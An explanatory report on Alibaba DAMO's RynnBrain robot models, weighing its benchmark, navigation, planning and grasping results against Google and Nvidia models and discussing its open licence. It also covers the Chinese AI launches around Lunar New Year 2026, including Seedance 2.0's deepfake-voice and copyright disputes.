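RynnBrain leads Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on four of the five benchmarks and trails on ERQA, which Google published. These results partly support Alibaba's claim but can't confirm it, because the claim covers 16 benchmarks. The July table marks DAMO's reruns with an asterisk. The scores for Google's model have no asterisk, so they presumably come from another source and may reflect different settings.

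Settings matter especially for this model because longer reasoning makes it more accurate. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a larger gain on questions about images and video than on pointing. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much reasoning the model used.

RynnBrain-8B's advantage over Google's model on RoboSpatial came almost entirely from questions that required pointing to a place. Li and colleagues report that RynnBrain scored 60.1 on these questions and Google's model 31.1, while the two were almost level on questions with verbal answers, at 80.0 and 79.3.

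RynnBrain leads on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on ERQA. But on four parts of RynnBrain-Bench, the July report gives the 32B version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 exactly the same scores as the 8B version. This suggests a copying error, so the 32B scores may be unreliable.

### DAMO's own benchmark

RynnBrain-Bench has 12,000 questions about 3,616 video clips of homes. Dang and colleagues created it because existing benchmarks mostly used single pictures or let questions identify objects only in words. A robot searching its memory of a house has to find the right moment in a video and then the right place in that frame. People checked the questions over several rounds.

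The benchmark produces six scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores answers to questions about objects and verbal answers to spatial questions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the correct answers. Formulas score the numerical answers and the marked places. To find an object, for example, the model must choose a frame in which the object has a correct box, then draw its own box so that the overlap is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

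RynnBrain-8B scored an average of 18 points higher than Qwen3-VL on these six scores, more than twice its average lead on the public benchmarks. An advantage was to be expected, because DAMO made the test questions from its own first-person videos of homes, using the same process as for much of the training data. RynnBrain had therefore been trained on similar rooms and wording, and on the same format for giving a frame and a position.

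Rival models had to follow that format from instructions alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 32B version of RoboBrain 2.0, an open robot model, both scored 0.0 on finding objects. They more likely answered in the wrong format than failed to recognise any object.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores show how much test conditions can matter. In February, DAMO scored it at 44.6 on questions about objects and 29.0 on spatial questions. In July, the same model scored 58.4 and 38.5, while RynnBrain-8B's scores were unchanged. RynnBrain still led by a wide margin, but its lead over Gemini on objects had shrunk by just over half since February.

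The formula for affordance points makes some models look closer than they are. For an answer in the right frame, the score is

exp(−d)

where d is the average distance from the model's points to the nearest correct one. If positions run from 0 to 1, as they do in DAMO's training rewards, a point that misses by a tenth of the picture still earns 0.90. A miss by half the picture earns 0.61. This helps to explain why most models scored above 80 on this part, including Qwen3-VL with 82.9 and RynnBrain-8B with 90.4.

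DAMO also used three parts of the benchmark to test RynnBrain-CoP, the version that marks places as it reasons:

| Task | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain-CoP-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Affordance points | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Areas | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Movement paths | 64.5 | 71.2 |
| Average | 70.4 | 73.8 |

The extra training helped with paths and helped a little with areas, but it did not help with affordance points. Some improvement was to be expected because the reinforcement learning calculated rewards with almost the same formulas that the benchmark uses.

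Dang and colleagues report that RynnBrain-CoP averaged 73.8 on three tasks, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 65.1. But their main table lists higher scores for Gemini on the same tasks, averaging 73.2, which would cut RynnBrain-CoP's lead from 8.7 points to 0.6. Gemini's lower scores come from a comparison in which every model used its reasoning mode.

### Tests by other groups

RynnBrain's advantage over Qwen3-VL was smaller when other groups did the testing. In *Anvil*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared many models on seven public benchmarks, using both their own runs and published scores. RynnBrain-8B averaged 63.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B 61.7.

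RynnBrain beat Qwen3-VL on one pointing test and lost by a similar margin on another. It scored 67.0 to Qwen3-VL's 34.3 on Where2Place, but 11.7 to Qwen3-VL's 46.3 on VABench-Point. If DAMO's training had simply made the model better at pointing, it should have helped on both. The results suggest that scores depend heavily on what the model has to point at, or on the required answer format.

On the other five benchmarks, RynnBrain led by 0.9 to 5.7 points. Ruan and colleagues also tested both models on a benchmark of their own, which was new to both models, and their scores differed by less than one point.

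RynnBrain did less well on a test of social situations. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIRIS*, asked 8,000 questions about first-person videos in which the camera wearer meets other people. The model had to identify whom to attend to, what that person wanted, and whether to respond. RynnBrain-30B-A3B scored 0.544 out of 1 overall, ahead of several older robot models but behind Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 0.589.

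That Qwen model isn't the one RynnBrain started from, so the difference doesn't prove that DAMO's training did harm. Zhou and colleagues also work for Tencent, a competitor in robot models. But DAMO had trained RynnBrain mainly on objects and places, so it would be reasonable if that training helped little with questions about people.

### Navigation

DAMO tested RynnBrain-Nav in simulated buildings that it hadn't seen in training. On R2R, a benchmark of written directions through such buildings, it reached the goal and stopped there in 58.6% of runs. On RxR, which has longer and more detailed directions, it succeeded in 56.1%. Both were the highest success rates in DAMO's comparison, which included methods that used depth sensors and panoramic cameras.

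RynnBrain's main weakness was stopping. It passed close enough to the goal in 71.6% of the R2R runs but succeeded in only 58.6%, because in the other 13% it didn't stop in the right place. StreamVLN, the strongest rival that also used only an ordinary camera, came close enough in 64.2% of runs and succeeded in 56.9%. RynnBrain therefore led by 7.4 points in finding the goal but by only 1.7 points in completing the task. StreamVLN also scored slightly higher on a measure that accounts for route length, with 51.9 against 49.6.

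The benefit of RynnBrain's pretraining is easier to judge in the navigation tests than on the question benchmarks, because Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL on the same navigation data. At 2B, RynnBrain's success rate was 7.2 percentage points higher than Qwen3-VL's, and it led at the larger sizes too. The 30B model did no better than the 8B models, possibly because it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time.

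DAgger, which trains the model on its own routes, made a similar difference. RynnBrain-Nav scored 50.6% before DAgger, below several rivals, then 56.4% after one round and 58.5% after two. Its final lead therefore depended on DAgger as well as on the pretraining.

Later systems have scored much higher. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports 81.0% success on a sample of 100 R2R routes, using a general VLM and software that provides it with 3D information. The best navigation-trained model reached 69.0% on the same routes. The smaller sample makes comparison with RynnBrain's 58.6% uncertain, but the choice of routes alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

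### Planning, with a person as the robot

DAMO tested RynnBrain-Plan separately from the robot's movements by having a person carry out the model's instructions with a handheld gripper. If the instruction was to put a cup to the right of a plate, the person did so, and the model then received a new picture. Failures in this test therefore usually came from the model's planning.

The four tasks were sorting food, tidying a desk, setting out tableware and clearing a table. Each had an easy, a medium and a hard version, and DAMO ran every version five times. The score was the percentage of steps completed. The table shows the averages over all 12 versions, calculated from the individual results Dang and colleagues report.

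| Planner | Trained on whole conversations | Trained on single turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| RynnBrain-Plan 8B | 75 | 23 |
| RynnBrain-Plan 30B-A3B | 84 | 25 |

Without training on the earlier turns of a task, both planners still completed many of the easy versions, with scores of up to 95, but they scored zero on the hard ones. This is the best evidence in the February tests that RynnBrain uses memory. However, the evidence only covers memory of steps in the current task, and the improvement came from a few hundred demonstrations in the final stage of training.

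The 30B planner did better than Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B in 11 of the 12 task versions. On the hard version of the desk task, it completed 75% of the steps, while the other two completed almost none. But DAMO had trained its planner on 100 demonstrations of this task and tested the other two without that training. The result therefore shows what a small amount of training can achieve, but not whether RynnBrain would plan better on a task that none of the models had been trained on.

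Clearing a table is a fairer comparison, because DAMO left that task out of the training. On the hard version, the 30B planner scored 100, Gemini 3 Pro about 60 and Qwen3-VL less than 10. But the pens, pen holder, cups and rubbish involved had all appeared in the training tasks, so the task was not entirely new.

With only five runs of each version, the smaller differences mean little. The 8B planner beat the 30B planner at all three levels of sorting food, but scored only 30 on the hard version of clearing a table. It scored higher on the hard version of the desk task (55) than on the medium one (41). The printed instructions for those two versions are identical, so any difference in difficulty must have come from the arrangement of the desk.

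### Thirty attempts at grasping

In the grasping test, DAMO put several objects on a table and instructed a real robot arm to pick up a particular one, such as one piece of bread among several. It ran 10 trials on each of three tasks, rearranging the objects every time.

DAMO compared RynnBrain-VLA with a Qwen3-VL model of the same design and with π0.5, an action model from Physical Intelligence that had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. DAMO fine-tuned all three for the test. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, a range of values reasonably consistent with the result.

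| Model | Touched the right object first | Picked up any object | Picked up the right object | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 (77%) | 59–88% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42–75% |
| π0.5 | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 14 of 30 (47%) | 30–64% |

RynnBrain-VLA succeeded five more times than Qwen3-VL. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 27% of such experiments if the two models were equally good. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that RynnBrain's pretraining made the arm better at grasping.

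A larger test could settle the question. If the true success rates were 77% and 60%, DAMO would need about 120 trials with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Robot tests are often small because a person has to spend time setting up each trial. In July, DAMO tested the next version with 20 trials per task.

The difference from π0.5 is more convincing, since a gap of nine successes would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. In the table, π0.5 picked up objects about as often as Qwen3-VL did, but it touched the right one first in only 17 of the 30 trials. Dang and colleagues attribute this to π0.5's limited ability to match fine details in the picture with the text.

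The researchers credit RynnBrain's lead over Qwen3-VL to its pretraining on pointing, which they say made it more accurate at locating objects. The recognition results don't support this, since the first object Qwen3-VL touched was always the right one. RynnBrain did better afterwards, when closing the gripper on the object and lifting it. Its pretraining could still have helped by teaching it exactly where to hold things, but this test can't distinguish that effect from chance.

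DAMO also joined the planner and the action model into a complete system and showed it finishing long tasks on a real arm. It published examples of these runs but no success rate. Its other tests don't supply one, because they measured RynnBrain's planning with a person carrying out the steps and its grasping on single objects. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports results for Google's complete system on eight long tasks. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the planner, 22% of attempts failed: 9% from bad plans, 9% from bad movements and 4% from misjudging whether a step was finished.

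## Was RynnBrain an open-source challenge to Google and Nvidia?

RynnBrain was a clearer challenge to Google than to Nvidia. In February 2026, developers could use Google's robot planning model only through Google's servers, while Nvidia had already published the weights of its planning model, built from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Much of the commentary that month still grouped the two companies together.

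### What commentators said in February

Bloomberg made the broadest argument, that if companies published their physical AI models, developers around the world could improve the technology and the West could lose its lead. Chinese companies mostly publish their AI models, while American companies tend to keep their most advanced ones private. In physical AI, Bloomberg reported, open releases had so far come mainly from universities such as Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley.

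CNBC also placed the release in a contest between China and the United States. eWeek quotes CNBC describing physical AI as a field that China has prioritised in that contest, and cites CNBC as reporting that developers could use RynnBrain for free. eWeek itself added Tesla to the list of competitors.

CNBC covered RynnBrain again that Friday in an article on several Chinese launches, which Hwang summarised for the South Korean outlet Digital Today. The article quoted Adina Yakefu, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Yakefu stressed RynnBrain's memory, which lets it recall when and where things happened and carry on with a task. Her point was about the model's abilities and would apply equally to a closed model.

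*The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, a post on the site of Yakefu's employer, Hugging Face, comes closer to Bloomberg's theme. It describes Alibaba's approach to open source as "an ecosystem and infrastructure strategy". That passage is about Qwen, which many developers already build on. For robots, the equivalent would be a planning model that many manufacturers adapt to their own machines.

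Charlie Zheng, chief economist at Samoyed Cloud Technology Group, called RynnBrain a leap for Chinese developers, according to eWeek, but thought Alibaba's position would also depend on whether it could build an ecosystem and get the models used in industry. Zheng was speaking to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

Alibaba's English announcement was milder than most of the coverage. Liu described RynnBrain's performance as "competitive with" Google's and Nvidia's models. Caixin reported that Alibaba said RynnBrain outperformed global rivals such as Google's model, and Huang called the release a significant milestone. Alibaba seems to have made the bolder claim to the Chinese press.

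### The case for an open challenge

RynnBrain's Apache 2.0 licence lets a robot maker change the model and sell robots that use the changed version, without paying Alibaba or publishing its changes. The company's main duty is to include the licence and the existing notices when it passes on a copy of the model.

The small models can also run on the robot itself. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the memory they need for the weights alone is roughly:

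- 2B: 4 gigabytes
- 8B: 16 gigabytes
- 30B-A3B: 60 gigabytes

The largest model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, which saves computation, but all 30 billion normally have to be in memory, so the 2B model is the easiest to fit in a robot. A robot that runs its own copy can keep working when the network fails, and it doesn't have to send pictures of the owner's home outside the building.

Open weights also let developers train the model further. The RynnBrain paper's Hugging Face page lists a training and fine-tuning framework and recipes for navigation, planning and action. These may be the most valuable part of the release, because DAMO's planner needed only 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks. A company with a different task could try the same method at modest cost.

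For DAMO's grasping test, Dang and colleagues could download Physical Intelligence's π0.5, change its input format and train it on their own recordings. But they used the closed model Gemini 3 Pro without further training.

Dang and colleagues also had Gemini write plans in words for π0.5 to carry out. The arm often grasped or placed things wrongly when the table held several identical objects or the task needed precise placement. The researchers present this as a weakness of plans without coordinates but give no success rates. A planner trained on the same examples as RynnBrain might have avoided some of the mistakes.

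A downloaded model also has the advantage of staying the same until its user changes it. A company that relies on an online service may have to retest its robot whenever the provider replaces the model.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes the wider case for Bloomberg's argument. Luong, a policy analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that open models and low prices bring Chinese AI more users, whose use leads to improvements that attract still more users. Luong's main evidence is that developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026, the largest family of derivatives on the site.

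That figure shows that Alibaba can attract developers, but it covers Qwen as a whole and is weak evidence about RynnBrain. A derivative can also be a minor variation, such as a compressed copy. For robots, a better measure would be the number of companies that build products on the model, and none of the February coverage named any such company.

The release also apparently lacked the action model and the training data, which made it less open than "open source" suggests. Liu calls the training system, RynnScale, "proprietary", but Dang and colleagues write that they released their training framework as open source. Liu may have meant that DAMO developed the system itself, or DAMO may have published only part of it.

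Even the published benchmark uses a closed model, GPT-4o, to help with grading, so anyone who wants to reproduce those scores needs access to it.

### How developers could get the models

Google offered its two main robot models on different terms. In September 2025, Parada announced that developers could use Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planning model, through the Gemini API, an online service that lets their software send requests to Google's models. Gemini Robotics 1.5, the action model, was available only to selected partners. Google also had an action model small enough to run on a robot, Gemini Robotics On-Device, but offered it only to approved testers. None of the three had open weights.

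Nvidia's approach was much closer to Alibaba's. NVIDIA (2026) announced new open models and data for robots on 5 January, five weeks before RynnBrain, including Cosmos-Reason2, the planning model, and GR00T, an action model for humanoid robots. In a forum post about the launch, Nvidia advertised several skills that Alibaba would soon promote, including spatio-temporal understanding, locating objects with points, and movement paths.

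| Model | Job | Access in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain | Planning | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| RynnBrain-VLA | Movement | Not on DAMO's release list |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Planning | Google's online service |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Movement | Selected partners |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B and 8B | Planning | Open weights, NVIDIA Open Model License |
| GR00T N1.6 | Movement | Open weights |

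The remaining difference between Alibaba and Nvidia is the licence. The download page for Nvidia's 8B *Cosmos-Reason2* model requires users to accept the NVIDIA Open Model License and confirm that they are adults. It also refers to US export controls and sanctions.

The licence allows commercial use, but unlike Apache 2.0, it ends users' rights if they remove a safety guardrail from the model without adding a similar one. This condition is described in the model card for a larger version, NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 32B* (2026).

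Many developers would hardly notice these conditions. A Chinese robot maker might still prefer Alibaba's licence because US-China relations could make an American supplier seem risky, although Nvidia's model card lists the model for use worldwide.

Like RynnBrain, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 can run on a robot. Jetson AI Lab gives instructions for running the 8B version on Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other machines. The instructions use a compressed version with one byte per parameter, which halves the memory for the weights to about 8 gigabytes.

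The instructions also limit the input to 8,192 tokens, although Nvidia advertises a maximum of 256,000. A robot maker that followed them would lose most of the model's capacity for long videos. RynnBrain-8B has the same basic architecture, so running it on such a computer would probably involve a similar trade-off.

Bloomberg's contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones therefore fits Google well but Nvidia poorly. Nvidia's January release was more open than RynnBrain on action models, because it included one and RynnBrain did not.

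### Whether open robot models came mainly from universities

Bloomberg doesn't name the university models it had in mind. One likely example is OpenVLA, an action model that researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions published in 2024. Even that project included people from Google DeepMind and the Toyota Research Institute. Between February 2025 and January 2026, companies released many open robot models of their own:

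| Release | Company | Model | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π0 | Movement |
| March 2025 | Nvidia | GR00T N1 | Movement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia | Cosmos-Reason1 | Planning |
| November 2025 | Xiaomi | MiMo-Embodied | Planning and driving |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Cosmos-Reason2 | Planning |
| January 2026 | Spirit AI | Spirit-v1.5 | Movement |

The date for Cosmos-Reason1 is its Hugging Face release date, as listed by NVIDIA (2025). Physical Intelligence published π0 in the openpi code repository and later added π0.5. eWeek mentions another recent release, LingBot-VLA, from Alibaba affiliate Ant Group.

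DAMO's own tests also show how many open models came from companies. In September 2025, it compared RynnVLA-001 with ones from Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. Three of the five open models that it compared with RynnBrain-8B in February were from companies too: Nvidia, Xiaomi and Alibaba's own Qwen team. None came from Stanford or Berkeley. (Dang and colleagues call Xiaomi's model "open-source" in one paragraph and a "proprietary competitor" in the next, but the first description is right.)

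Before Alibaba launched RynnBrain, Nvidia wrote in a blog post about its January releases that robotics was the fastest-growing category on Hugging Face and that its own robotics models and datasets led the downloads. The claim is Nvidia's own, and download counts can include automated downloads. Still, it suggests that companies had not mostly left open robotics to universities.

Bloomberg's claim was therefore out of date by February 2026. RynnBrain added a large, well-documented planning model to a field where several companies were already active. Huang reports, more narrowly, that RynnBrain's 30B version was the industry's first mixture-of-experts model of that size for robots.

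### What the rivals take from one another

Nvidia's planning models depend directly on Alibaba's work. At both the 2B and 8B sizes, RynnBrain and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 started from the same Qwen3-VL model. Nvidia's download page confirms this for the 8B version of Cosmos-Reason2. DAMO's benchmarks against Nvidia therefore largely compared two ways to train the same Alibaba model further.

Nvidia had also built Cosmos-Reason1 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the previous generation of Qwen, and it later built the 32B version of Cosmos-Reason2 on the 32B Qwen3-VL model. Alibaba releases Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, which lets Nvidia publish its modified versions under its own licence.

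Nvidia's use of Qwen complicates the idea that open Chinese models will erode the West's lead. It supports Luong's account of how Alibaba's models spread, but it also gave an American company a good starting point for a competing product, presumably at much lower cost than training one from nothing. Whether Alibaba gains more than it gives away depends on what it gets in return, such as improvements it can reuse or customers for its cloud services.

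Google kept its finished robot models closed, but it released open weights for PaliGemma, a small vision-language model that other companies use to build their own robot models. Physical Intelligence, for example, built π0 on it.

RynnBrain in turn depends on American technology. To train the 30B model, Dang and colleagues adapted code templates from CUTLASS, Nvidia's free library for fast matrix calculations on its chips. They used DeepEP, a library from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to pass tokens between processors. The use of CUTLASS strongly suggests that DAMO trained this model on Nvidia hardware, although the technical report doesn't name the chips.

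This dependence applies mainly to training. DAMO built its published software on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which also supports other makers' chips, so users may not need Nvidia hardware to run RynnBrain.

American models and data also helped produce the training set. Questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generated about text in videos make up about a quarter of the data for that skill, but only 1.3% of all pretraining samples. Meta's SAM2 outlined and tracked objects in DAMO's videos. Some of the planning data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings that Google DeepMind assembled with many university labs.

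DAMO could probably have replaced the GPT-5.2 questions fairly easily, since templates had already produced most of the questions about text. Replacing Nvidia's chips would be harder, because the training software for the largest model relies on code written for those chips.

Alibaba and Nvidia are also business partners. At its cloud conference in September 2025, Alibaba announced that it would offer Nvidia's development tools for physical AI through Alibaba Cloud, which would let robot companies use Nvidia's software on computers rented from Alibaba. Less than five months later, the press presented RynnBrain as an attack on Nvidia.

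Alibaba and Nvidia can compete over models and still both profit from the wider use of robots, so each has a reason to give models away. Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware, so it still makes a sale when a robot runs RynnBrain on a Jetson computer. Alibaba can earn money by renting out the computers that customers use to train their models.

Nvidia was well ahead in February by Zheng's test of an ecosystem and industrial use. In January, it announced that Boston Dynamics, Caterpillar, LG Electronics and other companies had new machines built on its technology. It had also connected its robot models to LeRobot, Hugging Face's open software for robotics. Liu named no robot maker or customer when announcing RynnBrain. In June, Chen reported that selected Alibaba Cloud customers were testing robot models, but these were new ones from the Qwen team.

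## The Chinese AI releases around Lunar New Year 2026

RynnBrain was one of at least eight AI models that Chinese companies released in roughly the three weeks before Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026. Most of the others were language models or video generators. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0, drew the most attention.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | Main use | Open weights |
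|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Language and agents | Yes |
| Early February | Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | Video with sound | No |
| 7 February (testing), 12 February (launch) | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Video with sound | No |
| 10 February | RynnBrain | Alibaba | Robot planning | Yes |
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | Coding and agents | Yes |
| By 13 February | M2.5 | MiniMax | Agents | Yes |
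| 14–15 February | Doubao 2.0 | ByteDance | Chatbot | No |
| 16 February | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Language, images and agents | Yes |

GLM-5 is meant for long programming jobs and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as filling in forms on a website. *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt AI model race ahead of Chinese New Year* reports that it has more than twice as many parameters as its predecessor and that it replaced Moonshot's model as the top open model on the comparison site Artificial Analysis. Zhipu had quietly put it online the weekend before the official release.

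Zhipu says it trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Desmarais, 2026, *These are China's new AI models that have just been released*). DAMO, by contrast, used Nvidia code to train the largest RynnBrain model.

Doubao 2.0, the new version of ByteDance's chatbot, is better at reasoning and multi-step tasks. Kling 3.0, from the short-video company Kuaishou, makes realistic clips of up to 15 seconds with speech in several languages, so it competes directly with Seedance.

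### How Seedance 2.0 makes picture and sound together

ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's detailed architecture, its size or its training data, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes. The previous version gives the best idea of how it works. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a single framework for video and audio based on MMDiT, a multimodal diffusion transformer.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a clip remains. An MMDiT has separate weights for each kind of data but compares all the data at every step, so the picture and soundtrack take shape together. If a skater lands a jump, for example, the model can adjust both the scrape of the blade and the frame where it touches the ice so that they match. A system that adds sound afterwards can only adjust the sound, because the pictures are already finished.

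In *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), ByteDance says the new model generates video and audio jointly, and that a user can combine written instructions with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. In one of its examples, the user asks for a 15-second film based on four images, which show a storyboard, the character, the setting and the props. A video clip can also supply a camera movement, and an audio clip can supply a voice or a rhythm.

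The model's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), lists clip lengths of 4 to 15 seconds and native resolutions of 480p and 720p. On ByteDance's own benchmark, the model scored well ahead of its rivals, with 3.75 out of 5 for motion in text-to-video, against 3.10 for Kling 3.0.

Votes on the public site Arena are better evidence, because the voters don't know which model made which clip. Seedance was the best model by this measure on 8 April, leading Google's Veo 3.1 by 79 points on videos made from text and xAI's Grok Imagine by 29 points on videos made from a picture. On a standard Elo scale, voters would prefer Seedance's clip to Veo's about 61% of the time and to Grok Imagine's about 54% of the time.

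### When Seedance 2.0 came out

ByteDance began open testing of its new AI video tool on Saturday 7 February on Jimeng, its app for making images and video, and officially launched it on Thursday 12 February. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* distinguishes the testing from the launch, and ByteDance's launch announcement is dated 12 February.

Most of the conflicting dates come from treating one stage as the whole release. Asia Society's *China 5* uses 7 February. Some accounts give 10 February, which matches neither stage, and Desmarais gives 14 February, two days after ByteDance's announcement. Huang and Yang still described the model as in testing on the 12th. The model's identifier on ByteDance's cloud service ends in 260128, so ByteDance had probably finished this version by 28 January.

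### A voice from a photograph

On Monday 9 February, Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, posted a video about testing Seedance. He had uploaded a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model produced speech that sounded almost exactly like him. It also recreated his office and showed him from behind.

Jimeng's operators reacted the same day. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) quotes them as saying they would no longer allow realistic photos or videos of people as references. Users now had to record their own face and voice to verify their identity before creating a digital double.

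A face doesn't contain enough information to reproduce someone's exact voice or show the back of their office. Pan is a popular online presenter, so the most likely explanation is that the model was trained on his videos and learned which voice goes with his face. If so, it probably couldn't do the same with a photograph of a private person. ByteDance's restriction covers both cases, but it only blocks the photograph, and whatever the model learned about Pan is still in its weights.

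### The dispute with Hollywood

The film studios' complaint was also partly about training data. A realistic clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop had spread widely online, along with new endings for *Game of Thrones* and fights between superheroes. On 12 February, the Motion Picture Association (2026), which represents the major American studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted works "on a massive scale" and told it to stop immediately.

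Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures then sent their own legal demands. On 20 February, the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. According to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), the association gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it was doing about the problem.

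ByteDance had already told the studios that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". The association rejected the implication that users were responsible, answering that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' films without consent and released it without guardrails (Davies, *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*).

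The two accusations need different remedies. If the fault lies with users, ByteDance can block certain prompts and check the finished clips. If training on the films was itself an infringement, filters would not undo it, and ByteDance would have to pay for a licence or train a new model.

In March, ByteDance suspended the worldwide release of its Seedance 2.0 model, as Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) reported. The model remained popular with makers of short dramas in China. ByteDance later added it to its video editor CapCut, where it blocks pictures of real faces and copyrighted characters.

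The MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* reports that they didn't share details. In public statements, they praised the guardrails in the newer models but did not mention training, so the agreement may have settled only the guardrails issue, the easier part of the dispute.

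### Why the launches came before the holiday

Chinese AI companies wanted to repeat DeepSeek's success of a year earlier. Around Lunar New Year 2025, DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model attracted a rush of users. The company's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of the download charts, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17%.

DeepSeek gave companies another reason to hurry in 2026. The industry expected its next model, V4, during the holiday, and Huang and Yang write that companies were rushing to release their own models first. A model released a day after V4 would have struggled for attention. V4 had still not appeared when the holiday began.

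The holiday audience matters most to companies with consumer apps. Hundreds of millions of people are off work and spend hours on their phones sending greetings, shopping and paying for things. Asia Society calls this the best time of year for a company to make its AI app people's default. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba together spent billions of yuan on digital red packets, a version of the traditional New Year gifts of money, to attract users. ByteDance gave Doubao users prizes including robots and smartwatches.

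It is uncertain whether this spending will pay off, because people who open a chatbot to collect a gift may not return after the holiday. Felix Wang, an analyst at Hedgeye Risk Management, told Huang and Yang that the companies were trying to build habits but would hurt their profit margins.

Investors were another audience for the releases. Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong only in January, and its shares rose by about 70% in the week it released GLM-5, helped by favourable initial coverage from JPMorgan. Kuaishou's shares had risen by more than 50% around the release of Kling 3.0.

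Galbot, MagicLab, Unitree Robotics and Noetix Robotics were official partners of the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve show, and ByteDance was the main sponsor. The Gala showed robots to a huge audience, but a stage routine can use movements that engineers prepared in advance, so it mostly tests balance and motor control. RynnBrain is for a different problem, such as finding a particular cup in a room the robot has not seen before.

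### One wave or several

The companies launched their models at around the same time but for different customers. Zhipu sells GLM-5 to programmers, and demand was strong enough that it raised the price of its coding plan by 30% that week. Kling and Seedance are for people who make advertisements, dramas and online videos, and Doubao is for the general public.

The models competed mainly within these groups. GLM-5 took first place from Moonshot, and Kling's closest rival was Seedance. RynnBrain was the only robotics model among the eight, so it did not compete with the others.

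The holiday explains some of the release dates better than others. It explains Doubao's very well, since the Gala and the gifts could send people straight to the new version. It explains those of GLM-5 and M2.5 less well, although their makers had reason to release before DeepSeek. It hardly explains RynnBrain's, because consumers on holiday have no use for a robot planning model. DAMO may have wanted to share in the press attention, or the model may have just been ready.

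Five of the eight models had open weights. The three closed ones, including Seedance, the most famous of the eight, came from ByteDance and Kuaishou, which own some of the world's largest video apps. Both companies can release a new model to their own users without help from outside developers, whereas a company such as Zhipu or Moonshot gains more from letting others build on its work.

### Could a video generator serve a robot?

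Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, published on 18 February 2026, links Seedance more closely to robotics, though its subject is America's cultural influence. It calls Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 "early world model engines" because they can generate coherent scenes, keep characters consistent between shots, follow directions and add sound.

These are good criteria for a film tool, but a robot's world model also has to predict failures correctly. If the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a mug's handle, a useful model would show the mug tipping over. Seedance generates video to match a description of the result, so a prompt for a robot lifting a mug should produce a video of the mug going up, even if the gripper is badly placed. That suits a film-maker, but a robot couldn't use the video to find out that its plan will fail.

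*Cinematic Sovereignty* also argues that Chinese companies have a data advantage because they own large video platforms. This helps less with robots, because short videos show what movement looks like but don't record how hard a hand squeezed or what commands went to a motor.

A robot could still use a video generator in a simpler way, by having it imagine the task done correctly and then copying the movement. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, tested this with 101 household tasks in a simulator:

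1. The video model received a picture of the scene and a written task, and generated a video of a robot arm doing it.
2. Software tracked the gripper and the object through the video and estimated their distance from the camera, which gave a path in three dimensions.
3. It worked out from these movements when the gripper should open and close.
4. A simulated robot arm followed the path, and the simulator checked whether it had completed the task.

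| Source of the movement | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| Seedance 2.0 | 16.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 14.6% |
| Wan 2.7 (Alibaba) | 13.6% |
| Cosmos Policy (Nvidia, trained on robot data) | 10.7% |
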